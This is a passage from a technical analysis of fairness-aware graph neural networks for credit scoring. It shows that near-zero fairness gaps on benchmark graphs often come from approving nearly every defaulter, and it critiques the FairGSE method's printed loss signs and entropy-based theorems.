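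Under this rule, every model they tested on the Credit graph had a balanced accuracy between 64% and 70%. FairVGNN, which masks features associated with the sensitive attribute, scored 65%. Ye and colleagues measured a false positive rate of 90.7% for the same method on the same graph, so its balanced accuracy in their test was at most 54.7%. The two teams also tuned the method differently, so the selection rule may not explain the whole difference.

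Comparisons between finished models can reward constant answers too. *Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks* combines accuracy and ΔSP, both as fractions, into a distance from the ideal result:

$$\sqrt{(1-\text{accuracy})^2 + \Delta_{SP}^2}.$$

A smaller distance is better. On the Credit graph, answering positive for everyone gives a distance of 0.22, while the ordinary GCN in Ye and colleagues' comparison gives 0.28.

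### Lost ranking and a misplaced threshold

A model with a false positive rate near 100% may no longer distinguish repayers from defaulters, or it may distinguish them but score nearly all of them above the threshold. The AUC helps to tell these cases apart. FairSIN's false positive rate on the Credit graph was 99.8%, but its AUC was 72.0%, only about two points below the ordinary GCN's 74.1%. FairSIN still ranked clients fairly well, but its scores were too high for a threshold of 0.5 to separate them.

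Two other fairness-aware methods in the same comparison, DAB-GNN and FairGP, had lost more of their ability to rank clients, with AUCs of only 62% and 64% and false positive rates of 78% and 85%. DAB-GNN's AUC had a standard deviation of 13 points, so it probably ranked clients well in some runs and hardly at all in others. On the German graph, Qian and colleagues measured an AUC of 62.5% for FairGNN, compared with 73.8% for an ordinary GCN.

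A lender can correct a misplaced threshold without retraining the model, but only if the model still ranks clients by risk. Moving the threshold can also bring back the unfairness that training appeared to remove. In the example with late payers, a penalty weight of 0.5 left scores of 0.89 and 0.52. Raising the threshold to 0.7 would lower the false positive rate from 100% to 34%, but would also restore every original prediction and the 20-point gap between older and younger clients. Ye and colleagues calculated FairSIN's ΔSP and ΔEO from predictions that were nearly all positive, so its near-zero gaps are not evidence that it would treat the two age groups alike at a higher threshold.

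## What the experiments show

Ye and colleagues measured false positive rates for nine models on three graphs. Their results on the Credit graph are the main direct evidence that models with small fairness gaps can approve nearly every defaulter. False positive rates calculated from accuracy and F1 in other experiments, including some on the German graph, add to this evidence.

### Nine models on the Credit graph

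The nine models were an ordinary two-layer GCN, seven published fairness-aware methods, and the team's own FairGSE, which adjusts the weights of the links. Among the seven, EDITS alters the features and links before training so that the two groups are more alike. FairINV tries to make the model ignore spurious correlations with the sensitive attribute, and DAB-GNN limits the distance between representations. FairGP is a graph transformer that works on one part of the graph at a time.

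Half of the clients were available for training (fewer where a benchmark's default limits the number of labels), a quarter for validation and a quarter for testing. Ye and colleagues ran the published methods with their original code and recommended settings, but tuned FairGSE themselves. A high false positive rate for a published method may therefore partly reflect settings chosen with other measures in mind.

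The table lists the models from the largest ΔSP to the smallest. All figures are percentages or percentage points, repayment is the positive class, and the ± figures show the spread between runs. The last column, balanced accuracy, is calculated from accuracy and the false positive rate. This is possible because accuracy is an average of the true positive and true negative rates, weighted by how common each class is.

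| Model | Accuracy | AUC | F1 | FPR | ΔSP | ΔEO | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 75.7 ± 0.5 | 74.1 ± 1.4 | 84.0 ± 0.8 | 46.0 ± 11.4 | 14.6 ± 4.3 | 12.3 ± 4.1 | 68 |
| EDITS | 73.4 ± 0.4 | 71.6 ± 0.7 | 81.8 ± 0.5 | 42.7 ± 2.3 | 11.5 ± 4.8 | 9.7 ± 4.8 | 68 |
| FairGNN | 73.4 ± 3.5 | 70.3 ± 2.9 | 82.0 ± 3.6 | 46.5 ± 21.7 | 8.6 ± 3.9 | 6.8 ± 3.2 | 66 |
| FairGSE | 75.1 ± 0.1 | 74.5 ± 0.4 | 83.3 ± 0.2 | 41.5 ± 1.2 | 5.1 ± 1.8 | 3.4 ± 1.9 | 69 |
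| FairINV | 57.4 ± 18.7 | 71.1 ± 2.6 | 59.9 ± 30.1 | 70.9 ± 9.1 | 4.9 ± 3.3 | 3.2 ± 3.5 | 47 |
| FairVGNN | 70.8 ± 0.9 | 70.8 ± 0.9 | 87.6 ± 0.1 | 90.7 ± 8.4 | 3.1 ± 2.9 | 1.4 ± 1.4 | 54 |
| DAB-GNN | 77.0 ± 1.7 | 62.2 ± 13.2 | 86.1 ± 2.2 | 78.4 ± 25.2 | 1.6 ± 2.2 | 1.3 ± 1.7 | 57 |
| FairGP | 78.0 ± 7.0 | 64.2 ± 5.8 | 87.1 ± 0.3 | 84.7 ± 9.9 | 0.7 ± 0.7 | 0.9 ± 0.4 | 56 |
| FairSIN | 77.9 ± 0.0 | 72.0 ± 0.9 | 87.6 ± 0.0 | 99.8 ± 0.4 | 0.5 ± 0.5 | 0.4 ± 0.3 | 50 |

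The four models with a ΔSP above 5 points have false positive rates between 41% and 47%, while the five with smaller gaps have rates of 71% or more. If the test set contained about 1,659 defaulters, the GCN predicted repayment for about 760 of them, FairGP for about 1,400, and FairSIN for all but about four. Ranking the models by accuracy alone would put them in almost the reverse order, because the three most accurate have balanced accuracies of only 50% to 57%.

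The differences between these two sets of models are mostly far larger than the spread between runs, but the differences among the first four models are not. The GCN's false positive rate has a spread of 11.4 points, so EDITS and FairGSE, which are 3 and 5 points lower, may be no better than the GCN on this measure. FairGNN's average is almost the same as the GCN's, but its spread is 21.7 points, so some runs probably approved far more defaulters than others. DAB-GNN varied even more between runs.

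Some of the printed figures cannot be right. FairVGNN's accuracy is identical to its AUC, including the spread, and is too low to be compatible with its F1. The balanced accuracy in the table is therefore calculated from an accuracy of about 78.4%, which is implied by FairVGNN's F1 and false positive rate. FairGP's accuracy has a spread of 7 points, which would have moved its F1 by much more than 0.3.

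FairINV's figures are harder to correct. An accuracy of 57.4% and a false positive rate of 70.9% would mean that it predicted repayment for 65% of repayers and 71% of defaulters, which is worse than guessing. That is hard to reconcile with its AUC of 71%, so FairINV is weak evidence either way. This does not affect the evidence from the other four models with small gaps.

### The Pokec graphs

Ye and colleagues ran the same methods on the two Pokec graphs, where the classes are almost balanced. The results leave out EDITS because it needed more than the 24 GB of memory on their graphics card.

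| Model | Pokec-n: FPR | Pokec-n: ΔSP | Pokec-z: FPR | Pokec-z: ΔSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 27.1 ± 3.6 | 1.7 | 27.6 ± 6.0 | 2.3 |
| FairGNN | 19.1 ± 6.4 | 2.5 | 27.2 ± 6.2 | 1.3 |
| FairGSE | 18.5 ± 0.3 | 0.9 | 22.8 ± 0.8 | 1.0 |
| FairINV | 23.8 ± 0.1 | 1.0 | 26.6 ± 0.2 | 4.8 |
| FairVGNN | 30.4 ± 5.3 | 0.9 | 59.0 ± 26.8 | 3.0 |
| DAB-GNN | 32.5 ± 1.3 | 2.0 | 29.9 ± 2.9 | 1.0 |
| FairGP | 19.0 ± 4.1 | 1.1 | 32.3 ± 11.8 | 3.2 |
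| FairSIN | 23.9 ± 8.9 | 1.1 | 38.5 ± 22.4 | 1.4 |

FairSIN and FairGP approved most or nearly all of the defaulters on the Credit graph, but on Pokec-n they have lower false positive rates than the ordinary GCN, so the methods themselves evidently do not force a high rate. This fits the explanation that class imbalance lets a model make the same prediction for everyone with little loss of accuracy.

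The comparison does not isolate the effect of imbalance, though. The GCN's ΔSP is only about 2 points on the Pokec graphs, compared with 14.6 on the Credit graph, so the fairness methods had much less to correct on Pokec. Varying the share of defaulters in one graph while keeping the gap between groups the same would separate the effect of imbalance from that of the initial gap.

False positive rates can also be high when classes are balanced. On Pokec-z, FairVGNN's false positive rate averaged 59%, with a spread of 27 points, and FairSIN's also varied widely. FairVGNN's ΔSP was slightly larger than the GCN's, so it did not improve fairness by this measure. Its accuracy was also lower, at 62.0% compared with the GCN's 69.6%, whereas a similar failure on the Credit graph would have raised accuracy.

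### Calculating the rate when a paper omits it

The formula given earlier calculates the false positive rate from accuracy, F1 and the base rate. Ye and colleagues' results on the Credit graph let us check it against measured rates for all nine models.

| Model | Measured FPR | Calculated FPR |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 46.0% | 45.3% |
| EDITS | 42.7% | 38.6% |
| FairGNN | 46.5% | 41.7% |
| FairGSE | 41.5% | 41.3% |
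| DAB-GNN | 78.4% | 73.8% |
| FairGP | 84.7% | 84.2% |
| FairSIN | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| FairVGNN | 90.7% | impossible (true positives exceed 100%) |
| FairINV | 70.9% | impossible (below zero) |

Four of the results are within one point, and three are 4 to 5 points too low. The two rows where the formula fails are the ones with doubtful figures, so it can also be used to check for misprints.

The low results for FairGNN and DAB-GNN probably come from averaging. The formula is exact for a single run, but papers usually report the average accuracy and average F1 over several runs, and F1 is not a linear function of the errors. Suppose one run matches the GCN, with a false positive rate of 45%, and another predicts repayment for everyone. Their average false positive rate is 73%, but the formula applied to their average accuracy and F1 gives 69%. The calculated rate is likely to be too low when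 some runs predict the same outcome for everyone and others do not. Averaging does not explain the result for EDITS, whose runs differed little.

The formula also depends on the base rate of the test set, which may differ from that of the whole graph. With the stated 51% of positive cases, it gives 23.6% for the GCN on Pokec-n, compared with a measured rate of 27.1%. If 49% of the test set were positive, it would give 26.6%.

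For single runs, the formula can be precise enough to give the number of people. Qian and colleagues list four results for NIFTY on the German graph, each from a different rule for deciding when to stop training. The test set has 250 clients, of whom about 75 should be bad risks. The formula gives 69, 66, 30 and 67 accepted bad risks for the four results, each a whole number to within rounding.

### The fairest-looking model in an earlier benchmark

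Qian and colleagues compared an MLP with a GCN, FairGNN and NIFTY, averaging each model's results over five runs. The next table gives their ΔSP values and false positive rates calculated from their accuracy and F1. The last two columns are for the version of the Credit graph from which they deleted many links between repayers and defaulters. The MLP's results are the same on both versions because it does not use links.

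| Model | Credit: ΔSP | Credit: FPR | German: ΔSP | German: FPR | Edited Credit: ΔSP | Edited Credit: FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 2.3 | 82% | 7.3 | 84% | 2.3 | 82% |
| GCN | 11.5 | 56% | 36.7 | 52% | 16.9 | 9% |
| FairGNN | 4.4 | 53% | 1.8 | 98% | 6.8 | 60% |
| NIFTY | 8.6 | 53% | 4.8 | 77% | 6.9 | 48% |

On the Credit graph, the MLP had the best accuracy, F1 and AUC of the four models and the smallest fairness gaps, but also by far the highest false positive rate. Its balanced accuracy was about 56%, against 63% or 64% for the others. The 82% figure for its false positive rate is probably too low, because four of its five runs apparently predicted repayment for everyone, which means a false positive rate of 100% in each. The fifth run would then have had a rate of about 36%, making the average 87%.

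FairGNN and NIFTY had smaller gaps than the GCN on the Credit graph without a higher false positive rate. The 3-point difference in false positive rate is too small to count as an improvement, given the errors in the check above, but neither method showed the large increases that Ye and colleagues found for other methods. Ye and colleagues also found no such increase for FairGNN. A model can apparently reduce ΔSP modestly without approving nearly every defaulter.

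The German graph is also imbalanced, with 70% good risks. FairGNN's ΔSP on this graph was 35 points smaller than the GCN's, and its false positive rate was 98%, compared with 52% for the GCN. NIFTY also had a smaller ΔSP and a higher false positive rate than the GCN. The test set has only about 75 bad risks, so each one changes the false positive rate by 1.3 points, but this is small compared with FairGNN's 46-point increase.

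The edited Credit graph shows most clearly how much a fairness method can worsen predictions, because the ordinary GCN was good at recognising defaulters there. It accepted about 9% of them, whereas FairGNN accepted about 60% and NIFTY 48%. AUC was also lower, at 84.3% for FairGNN and 76.4% for NIFTY, compared with 91.5% for the GCN, so part of the loss was in ranking and could not be recovered by changing the threshold. A lender could not edit the links in this way, but the methods can still be compared because all three used the same links.

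NIFTY's results on the original Credit graph under the four stopping rules show how ΔSP can shrink without the model improving. The last two columns are calculated.

| Rule for choosing the version | Accuracy | AUC | ΔSP | Clients predicted to repay | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest validation AUC | 60.4% | 69.3% | 13.3 | 52% | 31% |
| FairGNN's rule | 68.5% | 69.2% | 10.1 | 65% | 43% |
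| Lowest validation loss | 74.2% | 69.2% | 8.8 | 76% | 54% |
| Qian and colleagues' rule | 74.7% | 69.3% | 8.7 | 77% | 55% |

All four versions rank clients about equally well, with AUCs within 0.2 points of each other, and their balanced accuracies are all about 64%. They differ mainly in how many clients they predict will repay. As that share rises from 52% to 77%, accuracy improves and ΔSP falls by a third, but the false positive rate, which is the share of defaulters predicted to repay, rises from 31% to 55%. A paper that reported only accuracy, AUC and ΔSP would therefore make the last version look better than the first.

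### Constant answers on a German graph in 2026

*Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks*, a preprint from June 2026, proposes fairness methods based on sheaf diffusion. This generalises message passing by giving each link its own matrix for comparing the two nodes it joins. The paper tests the methods against many other models, including some that use no graph. Its German graph links clients to their ten nearest neighbours and is different from the one Agarwal and colleagues built. The groups are clients over 25 and younger ones, rather than men and women.

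Of the 250 clients in the test set, 178 (71.2%) were good risks, the positive class. Seven of the 27 models labelled everyone a good risk, which gave them an accuracy of exactly 71.2% and a ΔSP of 0.00. Another three labelled everyone a bad risk, which gave them an accuracy of 28.8% and also a ΔSP of 0.00. For most of the other 17, the client counts calculated from accuracy and F1 are again whole numbers, so we can work out how many of the 72 bad risks each model labelled correctly.

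| Model | Uses links | Accuracy | AUC | ΔSP | Bad risks recognised | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | yes | 67.6% | 52.1% | 0.8 | 16 | 78% |
| FairGNN, NIFTY, FairDrop | yes | 71.2% | 50.0% | 0.0 | 0 | 100% |
| FairSIN | yes | 72.8% | 52.7% | 1.0 | 4 | 94% |
| Graph attention network | yes | 28.8% | 50.0% | 0.0 | 72 | 0% |
| Logistic regression | no | 71.2% | 77.1% | 0.0 | 0 | 100% |
| XGBoost | no | 77.2% | 80.1% | 11.7 | 38 | 47% |
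| MLP | no | 76.8% | 78.9% | 18.1 | 43 | 40% |
| Reweighting | no | 76.8% | 82.4% | 9.2 | 37 | 49% |

Sixteen of the 20 graph models had a false positive rate between 76% and 100%. The other four labelled all or nearly all clients bad risks. Apart from logistic regression, the models that did not use links recognised between about half and three-quarters of the bad risks, where their false positive rate can be calculated. Reweighting, a fairness method for ordinary tables that gives some training examples more weight, had a moderate ΔSP and the highest AUC of all.

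The values in the ΔEO column are differences in precision, although the paper calls the measure equal odds in one place and equal opportunity in another. Either of those gaps should be zero for a model that labels everyone a good risk, but the paper lists 6.40 for FairGNN and the other models that did so. If one group in the test set had 209 clients, of whom 151 were good risks, and the other had 41, of whom 27 were, the precision gap for a model that accepts everyone is 6.40 points. The same group sizes also reproduce FairSIN's 5.80. The 6.40 is therefore consistent with FairGNN having accepted every client.

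The preprint acknowledges that most models ended up predicting the most common class, and suggests that the dataset is an obstacle to fairness, perhaps because its graph is artificial. The clients' features are unlikely to be to blame, since models that didn't use the links reached AUCs of 77% to 82%. Qian and colleagues' GCN had an AUC of 73.8% on the usual German graph, so not every German graph is this difficult. Fairness training cannot be the main cause, since the graph models trained without it also failed.

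Unstable training seems to have played a part. The models were trained with reweighted labels. If the reweighting gave the two classes equal weight, a model that cannot tell clients apart would do best by giving every client a score of 0.5, which is exactly the threshold. A tiny difference in that score could then make the model accept everyone or reject everyone. FairSIN's cross-validation results fit this pattern. On the preprint's measure of distance from the ideal result, accepting everyone gives 29.5 and rejecting everyone gives 70.5. FairSIN averaged 54.1 with a spread of 20.1, which matches a model that accepted everyone in two of the five rounds and rejected everyone in the other three.

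Most players in the same preprint's NBA graph belong to the negative class. FairSIN and two ordinary graph models predicted that class for every player, so their false positive rate and ΔSP were both zero.

### Whether the links help at all

Qian and colleagues object to using the Credit, German and Bail graphs as benchmarks. (Bail, also called Recidivism, covers defendants released on bail.) The links in these graphs come from similarities between people's features, so they mostly repeat information already in those features. They argue that if a network that ignores links, such as an MLP, does as well as a GNN, the graph is a poor test of methods designed to correct unfairness that comes from links. They extend the criticism to the Pokec and NBA graphs, where they found that the links add little unfairness or that fairness methods do no better than an MLP.

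Their strongest example is the Bail graph, where the MLP had an accuracy of 88.1% and a ΔSP of 0.8 points, compared with 84.5% and 7.4 points for the GCN. The MLP's F1 shows that it was not giving everyone the same answer. On the Credit graph, only the MLP's higher AUC supports the objection, since its low ΔSP came mostly from approving everyone.

*A Benchmark for Fairness-Aware Graph Learning* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) provides a more direct test. It compares ten fairness-aware methods on seven graphs, with three runs each, and includes DeepWalk as a baseline, which represents each node using random walks along the links and ignores the features. DeepWalk's AUC was 53.6% on the Credit graph and 56.9% on the German graph, so the links alone were little help in predicting who would repay. On the Bail graph it was 87.2%. Links based on similarity can therefore carry a lot of information,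 but the MLP did well on that graph without them, which suggests that the features already contained that information.

The objection limits what we can conclude from these experiments about networks of real relationships between borrowers. It does not explain the high false positive rates, because the ordinary GCN and FairSIN used the same links on the Credit graph, but only FairSIN approved nearly every defaulter.

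Dong and colleagues report their main results as AUC and ΔSP. Readers cannot calculate a false positive rate from these measures, so the results don't show how common the problem is. They do show that a model can reach near-perfect parity by losing its ability to rank people. On the German graph, CrossWalk, which steers random walks across group boundaries, had a ΔSP of only 0.35 points, but its AUC was 51.4%.

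Comparing results between papers is risky even when they name the same dataset. Dong and colleagues list 200,526 links in their Credit graph, about a seventh of the 1.4 million that Qian and colleagues list. Ye and colleagues list 2.9 million, but they appear to count each link twice. The ordinary graph network had an AUC of 74.1% in Ye and colleagues' experiments, 67.6% in Qian and colleagues' and 62.6% in Dong and colleagues'. These gaps are as large as most of the gaps between methods within any one team's results, so a method's false positive rate is best compared with that of a baseline that the same team trained on the same links.

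## FairGSE and the structural entropy approach

FairGSE reduced ΔSP on the Credit graph from the ordinary GCN's 14.6 points to 5.1 without raising the false positive rate. It is the only one of the nine models compared that was designed with false positives in mind. Ye and colleagues train a GCN while adjusting the weights of the links between clients to maximise two-dimensional structural entropy, so that messages pass more freely between age groups. They offer two theorems to explain why this should work, but the theorems are less convincing than the experimental results.

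### Two-dimensional structural entropy

Li and Pan introduced structural entropy in *Structural Information and Dynamical Complexity of Networks* (2016). They imagine a walker who moves from node to node, choosing each link with probability proportional to its weight. The entropy is the average number of bits needed to record which node the walker has reached.

The two-dimensional version divides the nodes into groups and gives each node a two-part code, with one part for the group and one for the node within it. *Resistance and Security Index of Networks* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2016) compares this to telephone numbers. Every call needs a local number, but only a call from another area needs an area code. Similarly, every step of the walk requires the code for the node within its group, and a step into another group also requires the code for that group.

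FairGSE treats the sensitive groups as the areas. For a graph $G$ with groups $i = 0$ and $i = 1$,

$$H(G) = \sum_i \frac{\text{vol}_i}{\text{vol}} \, H_i + \sum_i \frac{g_i}{\text{vol}} \log_2 \frac{\text{vol}}{\text{vol}_i}, \qquad H_i = -\sum_{v \in i} \frac{d_v}{\text{vol}_i} \log_2 \frac{d_v}{\text{vol}_i}.$$

Here $d_v$ is the total weight of node $v$'s links, $\text{vol}_i$ is the sum of these totals over group $i$, $\text{vol}$ is their sum over the whole graph, and $g_i$ is the total weight of the links from group $i$ to the other group. The sum containing $H_i$ is the part of the average description length that comes from the local numbers. For given group volumes, it is highest when all nodes in each group have the same total link weight. The sum containing $g_i$ is the part that comes from the area codes, and it grows as more of the weight lies on links between groups.

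Suppose four clients form a ring, A–B–C–D–A, in which A and B are older, C and D are younger, and every link has weight 1. Each group has two equally likely members, so a local number takes 1 bit. The two groups are also equally likely, so an area code takes 1 bit, but it adds only 0.5 bits per step on average because the walker changes group on half of the steps. The entropy is therefore 1.5 bits.

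| Link weights in the ring | Local numbers | Area codes | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal to 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Links within groups halved | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| Links between groups halved | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| No links within groups | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Link D–A removed | 0.92 | 0.33 | 1.25 |

Weakening the links within groups raises the entropy. Removing the link between D and A lowers it, both because fewer steps cross between groups and because the clients no longer have equal link weights.

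Methods that use structural entropy usually minimise it. Li and Pan look for the division into groups with the lowest entropy, because a walker seldom leaves such groups and they tend to be real communities. *Community Detection in Large-Scale Complex Networks via Structural Entropy Game* (2025) uses the same principle. FairGSE instead keeps the groups fixed and changes the link weights to raise the entropy, which makes the age groups less like communities.

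Ye and colleagues expect more message passing between age groups to make a client's representation depend less on age. They think more even link weights within each group may also bring more messages to clients in the negative class, so that the model recognises them more often.

The argument about age is plausible for the Credit graph, where only about 4% of the average client's links lead to the other age group. The argument about false positives is weaker. The entropy depends on link weights and ages but not on who repaid. Evening out the weights would help the model recognise defaulters only if defaulters had too few links, and Ye and colleagues do not show that they do.

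### How FairGSE trains

FairGSE gives each existing link a trainable number, which a sigmoid function converts into a weight between 0 and 1. It can weaken links but cannot create new ones. The entropy changes smoothly with every weight, so training can use its gradient. In the four-client ring, if links within groups have weight $w$ and links between groups have weight 1, the entropy is $1 + 1/(1+w)$, and training raises it by lowering $w$.

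Ye and colleagues found that this was not enough by itself. The network has to learn from a graph that changes at every step, and the graph may lose useful information as it moves away from the original. They therefore keep a second copy, the anchor graph, which starts out identical to the original. One GNN processes both graphs, and a small additional network converts its output into representations $z_i^a$ (from the anchor graph) and $z_i^l$ (from the learned graph) for each client $i$. A contrastive loss then compares the two:

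$$\ell_i = -\ln \frac{\exp(\text{sim}(z_i^a, z_i^l)/t)}{\sum_k \exp(\text{sim}(z_i^a, z_k^l)/t)}.$$

The function sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two representations point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The constant $t$ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. The loss is low when a client's two representations resemble each other more than they resemble those of other clients. FairGSE averages this loss over all clients and both directions of comparison.

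NIFTY's loss also rewards similar representations of the same client, but a network can satisfy it by giving every client the same representation. FairGSE's contrastive loss penalises this. If 30,000 clients had identical representations, the fraction in the loss would be 1/30,000 for each client and the loss would be 10.3, no better than guessing which client is which. However, the classifier can still score every client above 0.5 when their representations differ, so this loss does not prevent it from predicting the same class for every client.

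If the anchor graph never changed, the contrastive loss would keep pulling the learned graph back towards the original and its biases. FairGSE therefore moves the anchor weights $A^a$ slightly towards the learned weights $A^l$ in each epoch:

$$A^a \leftarrow 0.9999\,A^a + 0.0001\,A^l.$$

The anchor graph changes very slowly. After 1,000 epochs, the original weights still make up 90.5% of it, and their share would take about 6,900 epochs to fall to half. Even if the learned version of the four-client ring had no links within groups from the start, the anchor version's entropy would rise only from 1.50 to 1.52 bits over 1,000 epochs. FairGSE makes its predictions from the anchor graph, so unless training is very long, the reweighting must influence them mainly through the GNN that the learned and anchor graphs share.

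### The full objective and its printed signs

The description of the method implies that training should minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{cont}} - \lambda_2 H(G_l),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the cross-entropy of the predictions, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cont}}$ is the contrastive loss and $G_l$ is the learned graph. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the importance of the last two terms.

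The formulas that Ye and colleagues print do not match this. They define $\mathcal{L}_{SE}$ as $-H(G_l)$ and then subtract $\lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{SE}$, so the two minus signs cancel and minimising the total would lower the entropy. The other two terms lack the minus sign that a loss needs, so minimising them would train the classifier to give the true class a low probability and would push each client's two representations apart. All three printed terms would be correct if training maximised the total, but they write "min". The preprint and the published version have the same signs.

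The experiments cannot have used the task term as printed, because it would train the network to be wrong and give an AUC below 50%. FairGSE's AUC on the Credit graph was 74.5%. The sign of the entropy term is less clear from the results, and Ye and colleagues do not link to any code that would show which sign they used.

### What each part contributes

Ye and colleagues removed one part of FairGSE at a time, a test known as an ablation.

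| Version | What they changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Without the structure learner | Contrastive learning on randomly altered graphs, with no entropy term | Much higher false positive rate on the Credit graph, with fairly small fairness gaps |
| Without contrastive learning | Link weights trained for entropy alone | Lower false positive rate and smaller gaps than the GCN, but less stable and worse overall than the full method |
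| Without the slow update | Anchor graph fixed | Similar to the full method, but with larger fairness gaps on the Credit graph |

The high false positive rate without the structure learner is the best evidence that the learner helps, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the entropy term. Ye and colleagues replaced the learned link weights with random changes that drop links, hide features and remove nodes, so this version differs from the full method in several ways. Removing only the entropy term and keeping the trainable link weights would better isolate the term's effect.

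They also varied the two weights on the Credit graph. As $\lambda_1$ rose from 0.1 to 1, the fairness gaps generally shrank, but the false positive rate rose at high values. They found the best balance between the two at 0.5. When contrastive learning is too strong, it thus seems to raise the false positive rate, as the other fairness methods do.

The results for $\lambda_2$ are harder to reconcile with the theory. Ye and colleagues tried values from 0.5 to 5 and found that smaller ones gave a better balance between fairness and false positives. If higher entropy improves both, a larger $\lambda_2$ might be expected to help, at least until the entropy term began to interfere with the other terms. They argue that a large $\lambda_2$ makes the entropy term dominate the loss and prevents training from maximising the entropy effectively. But training normally improves the dominant term most,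 so a more likely reason is that the entropy term interferes with reducing the classification loss.

### Why the fairness theorem gives no useful guarantee

The theorems connect the entropy to fairness and to false positives:

$$\Delta_{SP} \le \sqrt{2(H^{\max} - H)}, \qquad \text{FPR} \le \frac{r}{1+r} + \sqrt{2(H^{\max} - H)}.$$

Here $r$ is the share of clients in the negative class, and ΔEO has the same bound as ΔSP. Ye and colleagues give the maximum entropy as $H^{\max} = \log_2 n + H(S)$, where $n$ is the number of clients and $H(S)$ is the entropy of the split between the groups. $H(S)$ is 1 bit when the two groups are the same size and falls as the split becomes more uneven. The objections below come from working through these definitions and the proofs, not from a published critique.

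No graph can reach the stated maximum. Li and colleagues showed that two-dimensional entropy equals the entropy of a plain list of the nodes minus a nonnegative quantity they call resistance. A plain list of $n$ nodes needs at most $\log_2 n$ bits on average, so $H$ cannot exceed $\log_2 n$. The stated maximum counts the age group twice, because identifying a client also identifies their age group.

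The difference $H^{\max} - H$ is therefore always at least $H(S)$. In the four-client ring, the entropy can reach at most 2 bits, but the stated maximum is 3. The bound on ΔSP is then at least $\sqrt{2}$, or 141 percentage points, although no gap can exceed 100. The bound is at least this large for any graph with two equal groups, whatever its link weights, and it exceeds 100 points whenever the smaller group contains more than about 11% of clients.

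On the Credit graph, the repayment rates of the two age groups and of all clients imply that the smaller group has about 9% of the clients. The entropy of the age attribute, $H(S)$, is therefore about 0.44 bits, so the theorem's upper bound on ΔSP is at least about 94 points. Ye and colleagues measured a gap of 5.1 points for FairGSE, so the theorem explains almost nothing about why the gap is that small.

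With a very small group, the bound can drop well below 100 points, but it can also be wrong. Suppose 100 clients form a ring, each linked to two others with weight 1, and only one is young. The entropy is 6.63 bits and the stated maximum is 6.72, which gives a bound of 44 points. Let each client's only feature be 1 if the client is young and 0 otherwise, and let both weight matrices of a two-layer GCN equal 1. Each layer then averages a client's value with its two neighbours' values. After two layers, the young client has a value of 1/3, its two neighbours have 2/9, and everyone else has less. A classifier that predicts default above 0.28 flags only the young client, so ΔSP is 100 points.

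The entropy measures only the links, but a GNN also uses features. *Learning Fair Graph Representations with Multi-view Information Bottleneck* (2025) notes that these features typically include the sensitive attribute. Weakening links between clients of the same age does not remove age from a client's own record.

A sound bound would start from the representations themselves. Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021), in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*, used mutual information, which is the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. They proved that if a representation $z$ has mutual information $I(z;s)$ with the sensitive attribute $s$, then any decision rule that uses only $z$ satisfies

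$$I(z;s) \ge g(\pi, \Delta_{SP}),$$

where $\pi$ is one group's share of the population and $g$ increases with ΔSP. Limiting the information therefore limits the gap. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) builds on this result.

The group's share matters because a rare trait contains little information in total. In the ring of 100 clients, even a representation that reveals everyone's age has only 0.08 bits of mutual information with age, yet it allows a gap of 100 points. Ye and colleagues bound the gap by $\sqrt{2I}$, which ignores the share and would limit the gap to 40 points. Their formula is valid for groups of equal size, but not for a group this small.

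### Why the false positive theorem fails

The theorem on false positives is meant to apply to any classifier trained on the representations. Such a classifier can predict repayment for everyone, whatever the graph looks like, which gives a false positive rate of 100%, so the theorem would have to allow that rate. But in the ring of 100 clients, if 22 default, $r/(1+r)$ is 18% and the theorem limits the rate to 62%.

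The mistake is in the last step of the proof. Let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the false positive rates of the two groups. Ye and colleagues first show that the overall rate is at most the average of $p_0$ and $p_1$ plus half the difference between them. They then assume that

$$\frac{p_0 + p_1}{2} \le \frac{r}{1+r},$$

and give class imbalance as the reason. Imbalance does not imply this. If a model predicts repayment for everyone, both rates are 100%, and so is their average, however rare defaulters are.

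FairGSE violates the assumption. Under it, the average of the two age groups' false positive rates on the Credit graph could be at most 18%. FairGSE's overall false positive rate was 41.5%, and the larger age group contains nearly nine in ten of the defaulters. Even if the smaller group's rate were zero, the larger group's would have to be about 47%, making the average 23%.

A separate problem arises in an earlier step, which bounds the difference between the two groups in the share of all clients predicted to repay. The proof then applies that bound to defaulters alone, but in the example of groups A and B, the false positive rates differed by 25 points even though ΔSP was zero. The bound on ΔEO has the same problem, because equal shares of positive predictions do not guarantee equal true positive rates.

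The theorem would still be false if the maximum entropy were corrected. The correct maximum for the four-client ring is 2 bits, which the ring reaches when it has no links within groups. The square root would then be zero, and the theorem would limit every classifier's rate to $r/(1+r)$, which is never more than 50%, but a constant classifier would still have a rate of 100%. In the original version, the overstated maximum often hides this error by making the bound too loose to contradict anything.

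Higher structural entropy cannot prevent a classifier from predicting the same outcome for every borrower. A valid guarantee would therefore need something that distinguishes repayers from defaulters, such as the classification loss or a limit on errors in each class.

### The 39% reduction and the results on the Credit graph

FairGSE's measured error rates and fairness gaps do not depend on the theorems, so they stand even though the proofs fail. The size of its advantage depends heavily on which method it is compared with. In the abstract, Ye and colleagues write that FairGSE reduces the false positive rate by 39% compared with state-of-the-art methods. This figure matches a single comparison, on the Pokec-n graph, where the false positive rate was 30.43% for FairVGNN and 18.46% for FairGSE. They call FairVGNN the second-best method there, which is true for ΔSP but not for the false positive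 rate.

| Graph | FairGSE's FPR | Lowest FPR of a fairness-aware rival | Reduction | FairVGNN's FPR | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 41.5% | 42.7% (EDITS) | 3% | 90.7% | 54% |
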